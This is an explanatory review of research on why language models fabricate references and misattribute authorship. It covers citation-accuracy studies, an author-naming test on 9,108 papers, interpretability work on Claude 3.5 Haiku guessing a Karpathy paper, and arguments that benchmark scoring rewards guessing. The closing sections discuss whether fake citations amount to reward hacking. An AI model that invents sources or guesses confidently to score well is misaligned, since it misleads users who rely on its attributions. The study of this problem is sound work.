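# Why language models get authors and sources wrong

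## What an attribution is and how a model can get it wrong

An attribution is a statement that a particular person, paper or institution is the source of a finding, quote, text or discovery. People often ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini who wrote a paper, who said a sentence or which study produced a number. These chatbots run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models often get attributions wrong, sometimes in answers that are otherwise correct.

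Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 earlier studies and estimated that about a quarter of the references in medical journals misreport the source they point to. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where that estimate comes from. If it answers "Reference Fidelity in Clinical Journals", a title made up for this example, it has given a *fabricated reference*, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. If it names De Lacey and colleagues, who published an early study of the same problem in 1985, the work is real but the credit is wrong, which makes the error a *misattribution*. The wrong name can also come from the user, who might ask, "Why did De Lacey find errors in a quarter of references?" De Lacey's team found errors in 15%. A model that goes on to explain De Lacey's reasons has produced an *accepted false attribution*.

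An answer may also name nobody. "Studies suggest that a quarter of references are faulty" is an *omitted attribution* if the reader needs to know whose estimate it is. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, call this "suppression" and count it separately from naming the wrong author. They found that models sometimes omit the author's name even when it is in their input.

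Finally, a model can cite a real paper for something the paper does not say, which is an *unsupported citation*. Jergas and Baethge did not count misspelled author names or wrong page numbers, because they wanted to know only whether the source supported the claim. Citing them for the statement that a quarter of references contain misspelled names would be an error of this kind. It would be hard to spot, since the paper exists and includes the one-quarter figure.

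### Content without its source

An attribution links content to a source, and a model can get either one right without the other. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers and had it name, from memory, the paper behind each answer. The answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, while the citations scored 0.0. On questions based on Wikipedia, which used different scoring rules, the answers scored 52.7 and the citations 23.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that the citations improved because a Wikipedia article's title usually names its subject, so a model can guess the title from the answer. The title of a research paper is much harder to guess.

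The zero should be discounted somewhat, because only the expected paper counted, even if another one supported the answer equally well. GPT-4.1 also had to produce the title freely, while the smaller models in the study could choose only from a list of real titles. In addition, GPT-4.1 graded the answers for accuracy, including its own. Still, scoring alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points.

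The gap makes more sense in light of how a model learns. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. This repeats over trillions of tokens. For a document made up of tokens t₁ to tₘ, training pushes up the sum

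log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁),

in which each term measures how well the model predicted one token from those before it. No term in the sum refers to where the document came from. Every document alters the same shared weights, and training keeps no list of which document taught the model which fact. Nor does the text come with labels for true and false, as OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

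A model can learn authors' names from its training text. If enough web pages mention Jergas and Baethge next to the title of their meta-analysis, the model learns to predict the names from the title, much as it learns to predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Authorship is easier to learn for a famous paper than for an obscure one.

In this way, a model picks up who gets the credit in the text, and that can vary. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. One was the radio, which Italians credit to Guglielmo Marconi and Russians to Alexander Popov. The models named Popov in 85% of their answers in Russian and in only about half of their answers in other languages. Such cases have no single correct name, and the models' answers mostly reflected this. Only 4.6% of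 75,896 answers presented one claimant and left out all the rivals. Guey and colleagues allow that the language effect may come only from which names occur alongside which inventions in each language's text.

Developers could train models to link what they learn to its source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attached an identifier to each document in a collection of fictitious biographies, then trained a model to give the identifier along with its answer. This worked reasonably well, but real documents proved harder. When Huang and colleagues simply appended titles to the training documents, only 2.4% of the citations that a small model gave for the science questions were correct. In a further test on newly written fictional documents, they trained the model on the same text more times. It then named the right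 title 74.6% of the time when given the full document, up from 27.0%, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer, down from 7.8%. The model had memorised most of the titles but could rarely get from a fact to the right one. On the science questions, the share of correct citations reached 32.6% only after the researchers added training text that restated each document's facts in many forms and tied them to the title.

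Another option is to search the model's training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that looks for passages matching a model's output word for word. A match shows where the words occur, which is useful for checking a claim, but it does not prove that the model learned the claim there.

### Closed-book answers and retrieval

A model answers *closed-book* when it answers from its weights alone. Many chatbots can also use *retrieval*, in which software runs a search, fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The model still predicts one token after another, but it can copy the title and the authors' names if they are in the input.

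Language models often make mistakes in citations even when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic entries. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Most of the errors were missing fields. Of all the fields, 1.8% held invented values and 1.0% held values from a real but wrong record. These two kinds of error roughly correspond to fabrication and misattribution.

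The models also got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new to be in the training text. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models lean on memory even when they can search. That is probably right, but part of the drop comes from new papers being harder to find through search. Separately, Khalifa and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees an answer is based on the documents the software fetched. A model can answer from its weights and cite a page that happens to be in its input.

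### The comparison with source amnesia

People, too, remember facts without remembering where they got them, which psychologists call source amnesia. They distinguish item memory, which is knowing that one has met something before, from source memory, which is knowing where, when and how. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the leading account, in which people work out the source of a memory from the sights and sounds in it, the place and time, the feelings, and the traces of their own mental effort. When those cues are weak, they fall back on familiarity and make mistakes. In the paper's experiment, 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot and tried a week later to recall where each idea had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than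 when the person had done both.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) apply the term to language models in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*. In their example, Meta's LLaMA-2 gave a short description of detritivores, organisms that feed on dead matter. When asked for a citation, it named and summarised a paper that does not exist.

The likeness is limited because a language model has no memory of encountering a source. Someone with source amnesia did once read the article or hear the lecture, but has lost the memory or stored too little of it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory in brains and in language models, lists memory of personally experienced events among the things the models lack. A person can sometimes recover a source by thinking back to the room or the page, but a model cannot do this from its weights.

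The comparison holds up better within a single conversation, because the text there marks who supplied what. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six Gemma and Llama models work through word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied it, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%. Humans err in a similar direction on such pairs, often mistaking a word they imagined for one they saw.

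### How often people misreport a source

Jergas and Baethge also provide a human error rate to compare with the models'. In this literature, a "quotation" is any use of a source to back a claim, whether or not it repeats the source's words, so a quotation error is a citation that is unsupported or inaccurate. The 28 studies they pooled, published between 1985 and 2013, gave an error rate of 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, affected 11.9% of references, or about six in an article with 50 references. A typical minor error is to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also counted citing a review instead of the original research as a minor error; without those cases, the total error rate falls to 21.5%.

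Later reviews that counted each use of a source, rather than each source, found lower rates. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) found 14.5%, and Baethge and Jergas's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) found 16.9%. Baethge and Jergas got 17.0% when they recalculated the rate for the original 28 studies in the same way.

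These figures are a baseline for only one kind of error. Jergas and Baethge excluded references that nobody could trace, so their estimate doesn't measure how often people fabricate references. The figures also don't cover omitted attributions. Baethge and Jergas point out that no study had measured how often authors fail to cite a source when they should.

### Worse than other facts, or just as bad?

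Attribution is a blind spot of language models only if they are worse at it than at other details that seldom appear in text, since they get plenty of those wrong too. One of OpenAI's examples suggests they are not worse at it. Its researchers asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They then asked for his birthday, which has nothing to do with attribution, and got three different dates, also all wrong.

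Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked first whether a model could supply the fact in its original passage, and then whether it could answer questions about it. Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Recall was worst for rare facts and for questions that reversed the order of the original text. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. Attribution questions will often have both problems, because most papers are obscure and "Who wrote this?" reverses the order of a reference list, which puts the author before the title.

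A theoretical result complicates the picture. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied models fresh from next-word training, before any further training to reduce errors. They proved that, for arbitrary facts that no rule can predict,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

Miscalibration here is the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. What someone had for lunch last Tuesday may appear once in the training text, but a published article usually appears many times, in other papers' reference lists, on its authors' web pages and in indexes. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model must invent references. If models do invent them more often than they garble other facts that appear equally often, rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala mention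 limited model capacity as one possible cause.

A fair test would compare attributions with other equally rare facts, preferably about the same papers and people. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the models got the author field right in 91.1% of cases and the page numbers in 77.5%, but the prompt had already supplied the first author, and the scoring checked only that author's surname. When the researchers required all the authors' surnames, accuracy fell to 79.6%, about the same as for page numbers.

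## Naming the authors of 9,108 papers

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models only a paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. They tested 9,108 papers, ranging from uncited to world-famous. Unlike the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic entries, these models could not search the web and were not given the first author's name. They got nearly every name wrong for obscure papers and most names right for the most famous ones.

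### The papers and the question

The researchers began with 10 million random records from the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 database of scholarly publications. They kept English-language journal and conference papers with 1 to 20 authors, and dropped any whose title or first author did not match a second database, Semantic Scholar. That left 1.92 million papers. The median paper had seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer. A simple random sample would have contained almost no famous papers, so the team sorted the collection into eight fields and thirteen citation bands, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096, and drew up to 100 papers from each combination. Some fields had fewer than 100 papers in some of the top bands, so the total is 9,108 rather than 10,400.

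The researchers used citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appears in the models' training text, which they could not measure. As a check, they searched the published training text of OLMo 2, an open language model, for each paper's title together with its first author. Papers with more than 4,096 citations had 661 matches on average, compared with 0.02 for papers with 0–2 citations. The search was crude because it needed the exact wording and capitalisation. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the average for the most cited papers fell to 18, which was still far higher than for the least cited papers.

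Each prompt contained six worked examples, followed by a question asking who wrote a paper, identified by its title and year. The model was told to return only a list of names. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. None had access to outside sources. A program counted a name as correct if the surname and first initial matched.

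To score an answer, Zhong and colleagues divided the number of errors by the number of distinct names in the true list and the model's list combined. If M names appear in both lists, H names are false and U true names are missing, then

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U).

Suppose A, B, C and D wrote a paper, and the model answers A, B, E, F and G. Two names are right, three are false and two are missing, so the error rate is 5/7, or 0.71. A perfect list scores 0, and a list with no correct name scores 1. The measure is fairly harsh, since a model that names four authors for a four-author paper and gets two right scores 0.67, not 0.5. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of false names in the answer alone, which is 3/5 in the first example, and found the same pattern.

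### Errors fall as citations rise

For papers with 0–2 citations, the error rate was above 0.98 for every model. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.364 for GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement comes among papers with more than 128 citations, which make up fewer than one in twenty. Averaged over the three models, 90% of the names in an answer were false for papers with 65–128 citations, 70% for those with 513–1,024 and 24% for those with more than 4,096. In a sample with the same mix of citation counts as the full 1.92 million papers, about 95% of the names in a typical answer would be false.

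Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of authors, title length, year and field, which might also affect how easy a paper's authors are to name. GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 0.85 in physics to 0.97 in materials science. Zhong and colleagues suspect that more of the materials science literature is behind paywalls or in PDFs that are hard to process, but they did not test this.

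*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found the same link between citations and accuracy in a smaller study. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi estimates that the model reproduces a reference almost word for word once the paper has about 1,200 citations.

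That looks too optimistic compared with the larger study, in which more than half the names were false for papers with 1,025–2,048 citations. The most likely reason is that GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend, and would tend to choose ones it could reproduce. Even then, the most cited paper among its faulty references had more than 19,000 citations. GPT-4.1 listed authors who matched Ian Goodfellow's team, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", apparently a blend of the team's own titles and those of other people's surveys.

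### First authors, co-authors and invented teams

Models name first authors more reliably than their co-authors. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth in 70.5%. Last authors, who are often the senior members of a team, had no advantage.

Niimi offers a plausible explanation. Web pages and articles often mention a paper's title and first author, but the full list of authors rarely appears outside reference lists. In the GPT-4.1 references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations.

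*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a test in which each model generated about 12,000 computer science references from memory. Every model was less accurate on authors than on title, venue, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). This may not mean that attribution is a blind spot, because an author list usually contains several names and so has more chances to go wrong than a year does. Niimi's results suggest that co-authors account for many of the errors, and that models learn a paper's first author sooner than its journal.

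When a model cannot recall the authors, it makes up a team of a believable size. For papers with a single author, the three models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. The prompt allowed for a single name, since two of its six examples had only one author. The number of names seems to have depended on the field instead. For single-author papers, the models gave 3.1 names in medicine, where teams are large, and 2.1 in mathematics, where they are small. The mix of invented names also resembled the mix of real ones, with Chinese names making up 16.2% of the names in the collection and 17.3% of the false ones.

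### Can a model recognise authors it cannot name?

A model that fails to name a paper's authors may never have stored the names, or may have stored them but be unable to recall them. To tell these apart, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 9,108 titles as multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the real author list and three others of the same length, filled with random names from the same field.

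For papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o picked the real list 84% of the time. Because guessing alone would succeed 25% of the time, the researchers applied a correction,

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75,

which turns 84% into 79%. When GPT-4o had to name the authors of those papers itself, it scored less than 1%, counting the score as one minus the error rate. The researchers conclude that the model has stored many more authors than it can produce, so that its errors on obscure papers come mainly from failed recall.

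Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia results fit this conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Their test of storage was stricter, though, because the model had to produce the fact itself. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is probably easier to learn from than a paper nobody cites.

The 79% could also mean that GPT-4o picked the names that best fit the title, without having stored who wrote the paper. One of the examples in the prompt, a 2017 paper about a virus in chicken embryos, has twelve authors, all with Chinese surnames. Twelve biologists picked at random would almost never all have Chinese surnames. A model could choose that list because the names look like a real team, or because it associates one of them with poultry disease.

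Choosing also takes much less information than naming. A model needs two bits to pick one option out of four, but it could need about 19 to pick one surname from the 715,837 in the collection. A faint association might therefore be enough to pick the right list but far too weak to produce a name.

Multiple-choice tests are known for this kind of weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answers from the options alone, without the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, it scored 41%, where guessing would give about 10%. Unlike GPT-4o, it had been trained on similar questions, but it scored 23% even without that training. Zhong and colleagues don't report showing GPT-4o the four author lists without the title, which would test for this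 weakness.

### Harder wrong answers

They repeated the test with two versions of harder wrong answers. In the first, each wrong answer was the real author list with one name replaced by someone else from the field. In the second, they kept the first author and replaced one co-author with someone who had worked with the first author on another paper. For single-author papers, the wrong answers in the second version were three of the author's collaborators. The table gives GPT-4o's results, with the multiple-choice scores corrected for chance.

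| Citations | Naming the authors | Choosing: random names | Choosing: one name from the field | Choosing: one collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 33–64 | 3.8% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| 513–1,024 | 18.2% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 81.8% |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Swapping in one name from the field made almost no difference for the least cited papers. The researchers take this as strong support for their conclusion, since each false list now differs from the real one by a single name. But the swaps also add a clue. Suppose the real list is A, B, C, D, and the false ones are X, B, C, D, then A, Y, C, D, then A, B, Z, D. Each real author appears in at least three of the four lists, while X, Y and Z appear once each. Anyone who counts the names can find the real list without knowing anything about the paper. NCCPA (2021), which certifies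 physician assistants in the United States, warns exam writers about this flaw, which it calls "convergence". The clue disappears only when the paper has one author or all three swaps replace the same person. It is unknown whether GPT-4o used the clue, so the result is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

Collaborators are a better test because everyone on the lists could plausibly have worked on the paper. With them, the score for the least cited papers fell from 79% to 53%, so about a third of the original result depended on the wrong answers being easy. A score of 53% is still far too high for guesswork, but it probably overstates what GPT-4o has stored. Counting names still helps with many papers that have three or more authors, and a collaborator from another project may fit the title less well than the real co-author.

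Two other findings make it hard to believe that models have stored who wrote most obscure papers. First, the search of OLMo 2's training text found matches for no more than a handful of the 499 least cited papers. GPT-4o was trained on different text, and the search will have missed some mentions, but a model cannot store authors who were not in its training text. Second, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning step by step recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, yet it got almost every author wrong for the least cited papers. The comparison is loose, since only GPT-4o took the multiple-choice test.

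The evidence for failed recall is much stronger for well-known papers. On papers with more than 256 citations, GPT-4o scored between 82% and 95% even against collaborators, but between 13% and 65% when it had to name the authors. The experiment doesn't show how much the model has stored about the obscure papers that make up most of the literature.

A method from *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) could help settle this. It gives the model only the first token of the correct answer, and the model has to produce the rest. As a control, it also supplies wrong first tokens that are just as likely and belong to the same type of answer. The model has no list of options, so it could not succeed by comparing them.

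### Signs of fame inside the model

Zhong and colleagues also looked for traces of a paper's prominence inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, just before the model produced its first name.

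On papers not used to fit it, the probe explained 61.5% of the variation in citations for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. A formula using only the title's wording explained 13%, and one using the field, year, title length and number of authors explained 4%. So a model's hidden state reflects how well known a paper is before the model gives any names, and the title's wording accounts for only a small part of that. Both models made fewer errors on papers that the probe rated as better known, but they did badly throughout. Qwen's error rate was 0.994 for the tenth of papers with the lowest ratings and 0.843 for the tenth with the highest.

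A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the hidden states directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for correctly and wrongly attributed papers, then subtracted twice that difference while each model answered questions about 50 papers that it normally got right. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% for Qwen and from 36% to 82% for Mistral.

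Part of this came from disturbing the model at all, since random changes of the same size raised the error rates to 30–48% and 48–52%. Mistral's starting rate of 36% is also oddly high for papers it was supposed to get right. Steering along the direction that the probe had linked to citations was more telling, with error rates of 58% and 64%, again higher than under any of the random changes. The signal for prominence therefore seems to affect the answers, though 50 papers per model is a small sample.

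Steering the other way did not help the models name authors they had missed. This is unsurprising if the direction mostly encodes how familiar a paper is, because strengthening that signal does not supply a missing name. The researchers do not claim that the direction causes the errors or that steering could fix them.

### What changes with search or the option to decline

All three main models are older than the ones companies now offer, and newer models may have learned more authors. The results also do not apply to a chatbot that looks the paper up. With search, the models tested by Rao and Callison-Burch gave every author's surname correctly for 87.4% of popular papers and 77.0% of papers with few citations. They already had the first author's name, which made the task easier, but a paper's obscurity matters much less when a model can search.

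Zhong and colleagues also told the models to give only names, with no option to decline. The error rates therefore measure how often a model is wrong when it has to answer, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use might sometimes admit that it does not know. Letting a model leave gaps may not be enough to prevent invented references, however. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave blank any field it was unsure of, and 17 of its 100 references still matched no known paper. Zhong and colleagues did not test how many fewer authors the models would invent if they could answer "unknown".

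## "Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy": why a model guesses

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When the researchers asked for a paper by their less famous colleague Josh Batson, Haiku declined and said it had no reliable information about one.

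The guess is easy to understand because Karpathy works on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is among the best known in the field. He also co-wrote a different paper about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which may have strengthened the association. It is less obvious why Haiku answered at all instead of declining, as it did for Batson. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced both responses through the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

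### Declining by default

The team built a second model that approximates Haiku's computation with 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Michael Jordan. For a single prompt, the researchers could graph which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. Each graph was only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by changing the same features in Haiku.

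The researchers first gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". Haiku had no information about a Michael Batkin, but text of this kind usually goes on to name a sport. In a chat, it instead apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Anthropic had trained it further to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

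The graphs suggest that the chat version works like this:

1. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. When the prompt contains a name, "unknown name" features add to the push. These also seem to be on unless something suppresses them.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the other two groups. The model then answers.

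Michael Jordan's name triggered the third step, and Haiku answered "Basketball". For Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active, so the "can't answer" features stayed on by default. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features enough for Haiku to answer with a plausible title. The mechanism seems to have responded to the familiar name, whether or not Haiku could recall a paper by Karpathy.

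Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that this can happen when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, since the guess came from the right field. Lindsey and colleagues also inferred that Haiku did not know a real paper by Karpathy, but they did not test this. His papers are widely cited, so the model may have stored one and failed to recall it.

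### Turning the features up and down

The researchers could produce both kinds of answer by changing the features:

| Question about | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthened | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Weakened | Sometimes answers with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Josh Batson | Strengthened | Makes up an answer instead of declining |
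| Andrej Karpathy | Weakened | Eventually declines |

Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes that did have an effect had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues believe they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents those successes. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a familiar name can trigger a wrong attribution, but it does not show how often this happens.

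### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the hidden states for directions that were active almost exclusively for one group. The best directions worked for all four types. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

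The team then steered the models along these directions while asking them 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

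Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with a tool trained on the base model, which has had only next-word training. Since the directions also affected the chat version, the researchers suggest that later training used a signal that was already there. The signal for a paper's fame that Zhong and colleagues found in two other open models may be of the same kind.

Later work suggests that the link between recognising a name and declining is looser than this. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the real from the invented perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering along one direction that separated them perfectly made the model decline less often. Strengthening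 a feature that responds to unfamiliar names, by up to fifty times, had no effect on refusals. The direction that did make the model decline was almost at right angles to the ones that detected invented names.

This seems to conflict with Ferrando's result, since both teams used the same small model, but they changed different features. Ferrando's best directions came from the middle layers, whereas the feature that Galeone and colleagues strengthened was in layer 22 of 26, perhaps too late to affect whether the model declines. Either way, a model can have a clear internal sign that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

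With a familiar name, though, the internal signs may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual questions. They sorted the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject's name, measured by how far the model's predictions shifted when they blocked information from the name. For example, the wrong answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago depends strongly on his name, because the model has learned to link Obama closely with Chicago. If the model has hardly encountered a person, a wrong answer about their birthplace doesn't depend strongly on the name.

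The researchers then trained the models to decline questions they had got wrong while still answering those they had got right. This worked for 82% of the errors that did not depend on the name, but for only 33% of those that did. Inside the model, the name-dependent errors looked much like correct recall. In Llama, they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. The Karpathy answer is probably an error of this kind, although Cheang and colleagues did not test authorship. If so, it may be harder to train away than an invented paper by an unknown author.

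### Why next-word training leads to guesses

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more general reason for guessing. Two of its four authors, Kalai and Vempala, had earlier proved a theorem linking false statements to facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The paper extends that theorem to questions and to answers such as "I don't know".

The proof starts from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is true. Half the statements are true, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a judge by treating statements to which it gives a high enough probability as true and the rest as false. The paper proves that

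rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − miscalibration − a small term.

The last term is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce false ones, unless its probabilities are badly calibrated.

No rule predicts a birthday, so a model can judge whether a date is right only if the training text contained that birthday. The paper estimates how often it was missing by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. If the model imitates text that normally gives a date, it will give dates for these birthdays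 too, and they will almost always be wrong.

This doesn't explain the Karpathy answer very well, since Karpathy's papers are far from rare. Faulty recall or a misleading association is a more likely cause. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer. OpenAI's researchers point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would imitate human text poorly, and next-word training is meant to produce a good imitation.

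### Why tests reward a guess

Developers train models further after the next-word stage, partly to reduce false answers. The paper argues that guessing survives because most tests of language models reward it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right author. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess scores 0.1 on average and declining scores 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess scores

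0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6,

and declining is much better. With a penalty of 3, a guess pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's researchers propose stating the required confidence, t, in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

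The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, depends on how errors are scored. OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. With a 3-point penalty for each error, it would score −201 per 100 questions, and the newer model would score −56.

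The scoring argument does not explain why Haiku guessed for Karpathy and declined for Batson, because the same training produced both answers. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found help explain the difference. If training rewards answering, even a weak sign of familiarity may be enough to make the model guess.

### Objections to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and declining. It only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't remove the need to produce some. This describes the mechanism correctly but barely weakens the argument, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more likely. Haiku named a sport for Batkin without chat formatting but declined to in a chat, so more than the style of its output changed.

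Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it correctly named an author whom Wikipedia never mentions, while a misattribution that Wikipedia repeats would count as a fact. The newer paper separates true statements from errors, but its proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. According to the paper, the errors in real text should make models worse.

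A more serious weakness is that the argument lacks direct evidence that rewards cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for such evidence by asking three open base models, and nine versions of them from later stages of training, 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions.

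This supports OpenAI's account less than it first appears to. Most of the rise came in the first of the later stages, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before it is trained on people's preferences and on rewards. The base models also rarely cited anything, so they had fewer chances to invent a reference. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where models should be most likely to invent a reference, but it was not.

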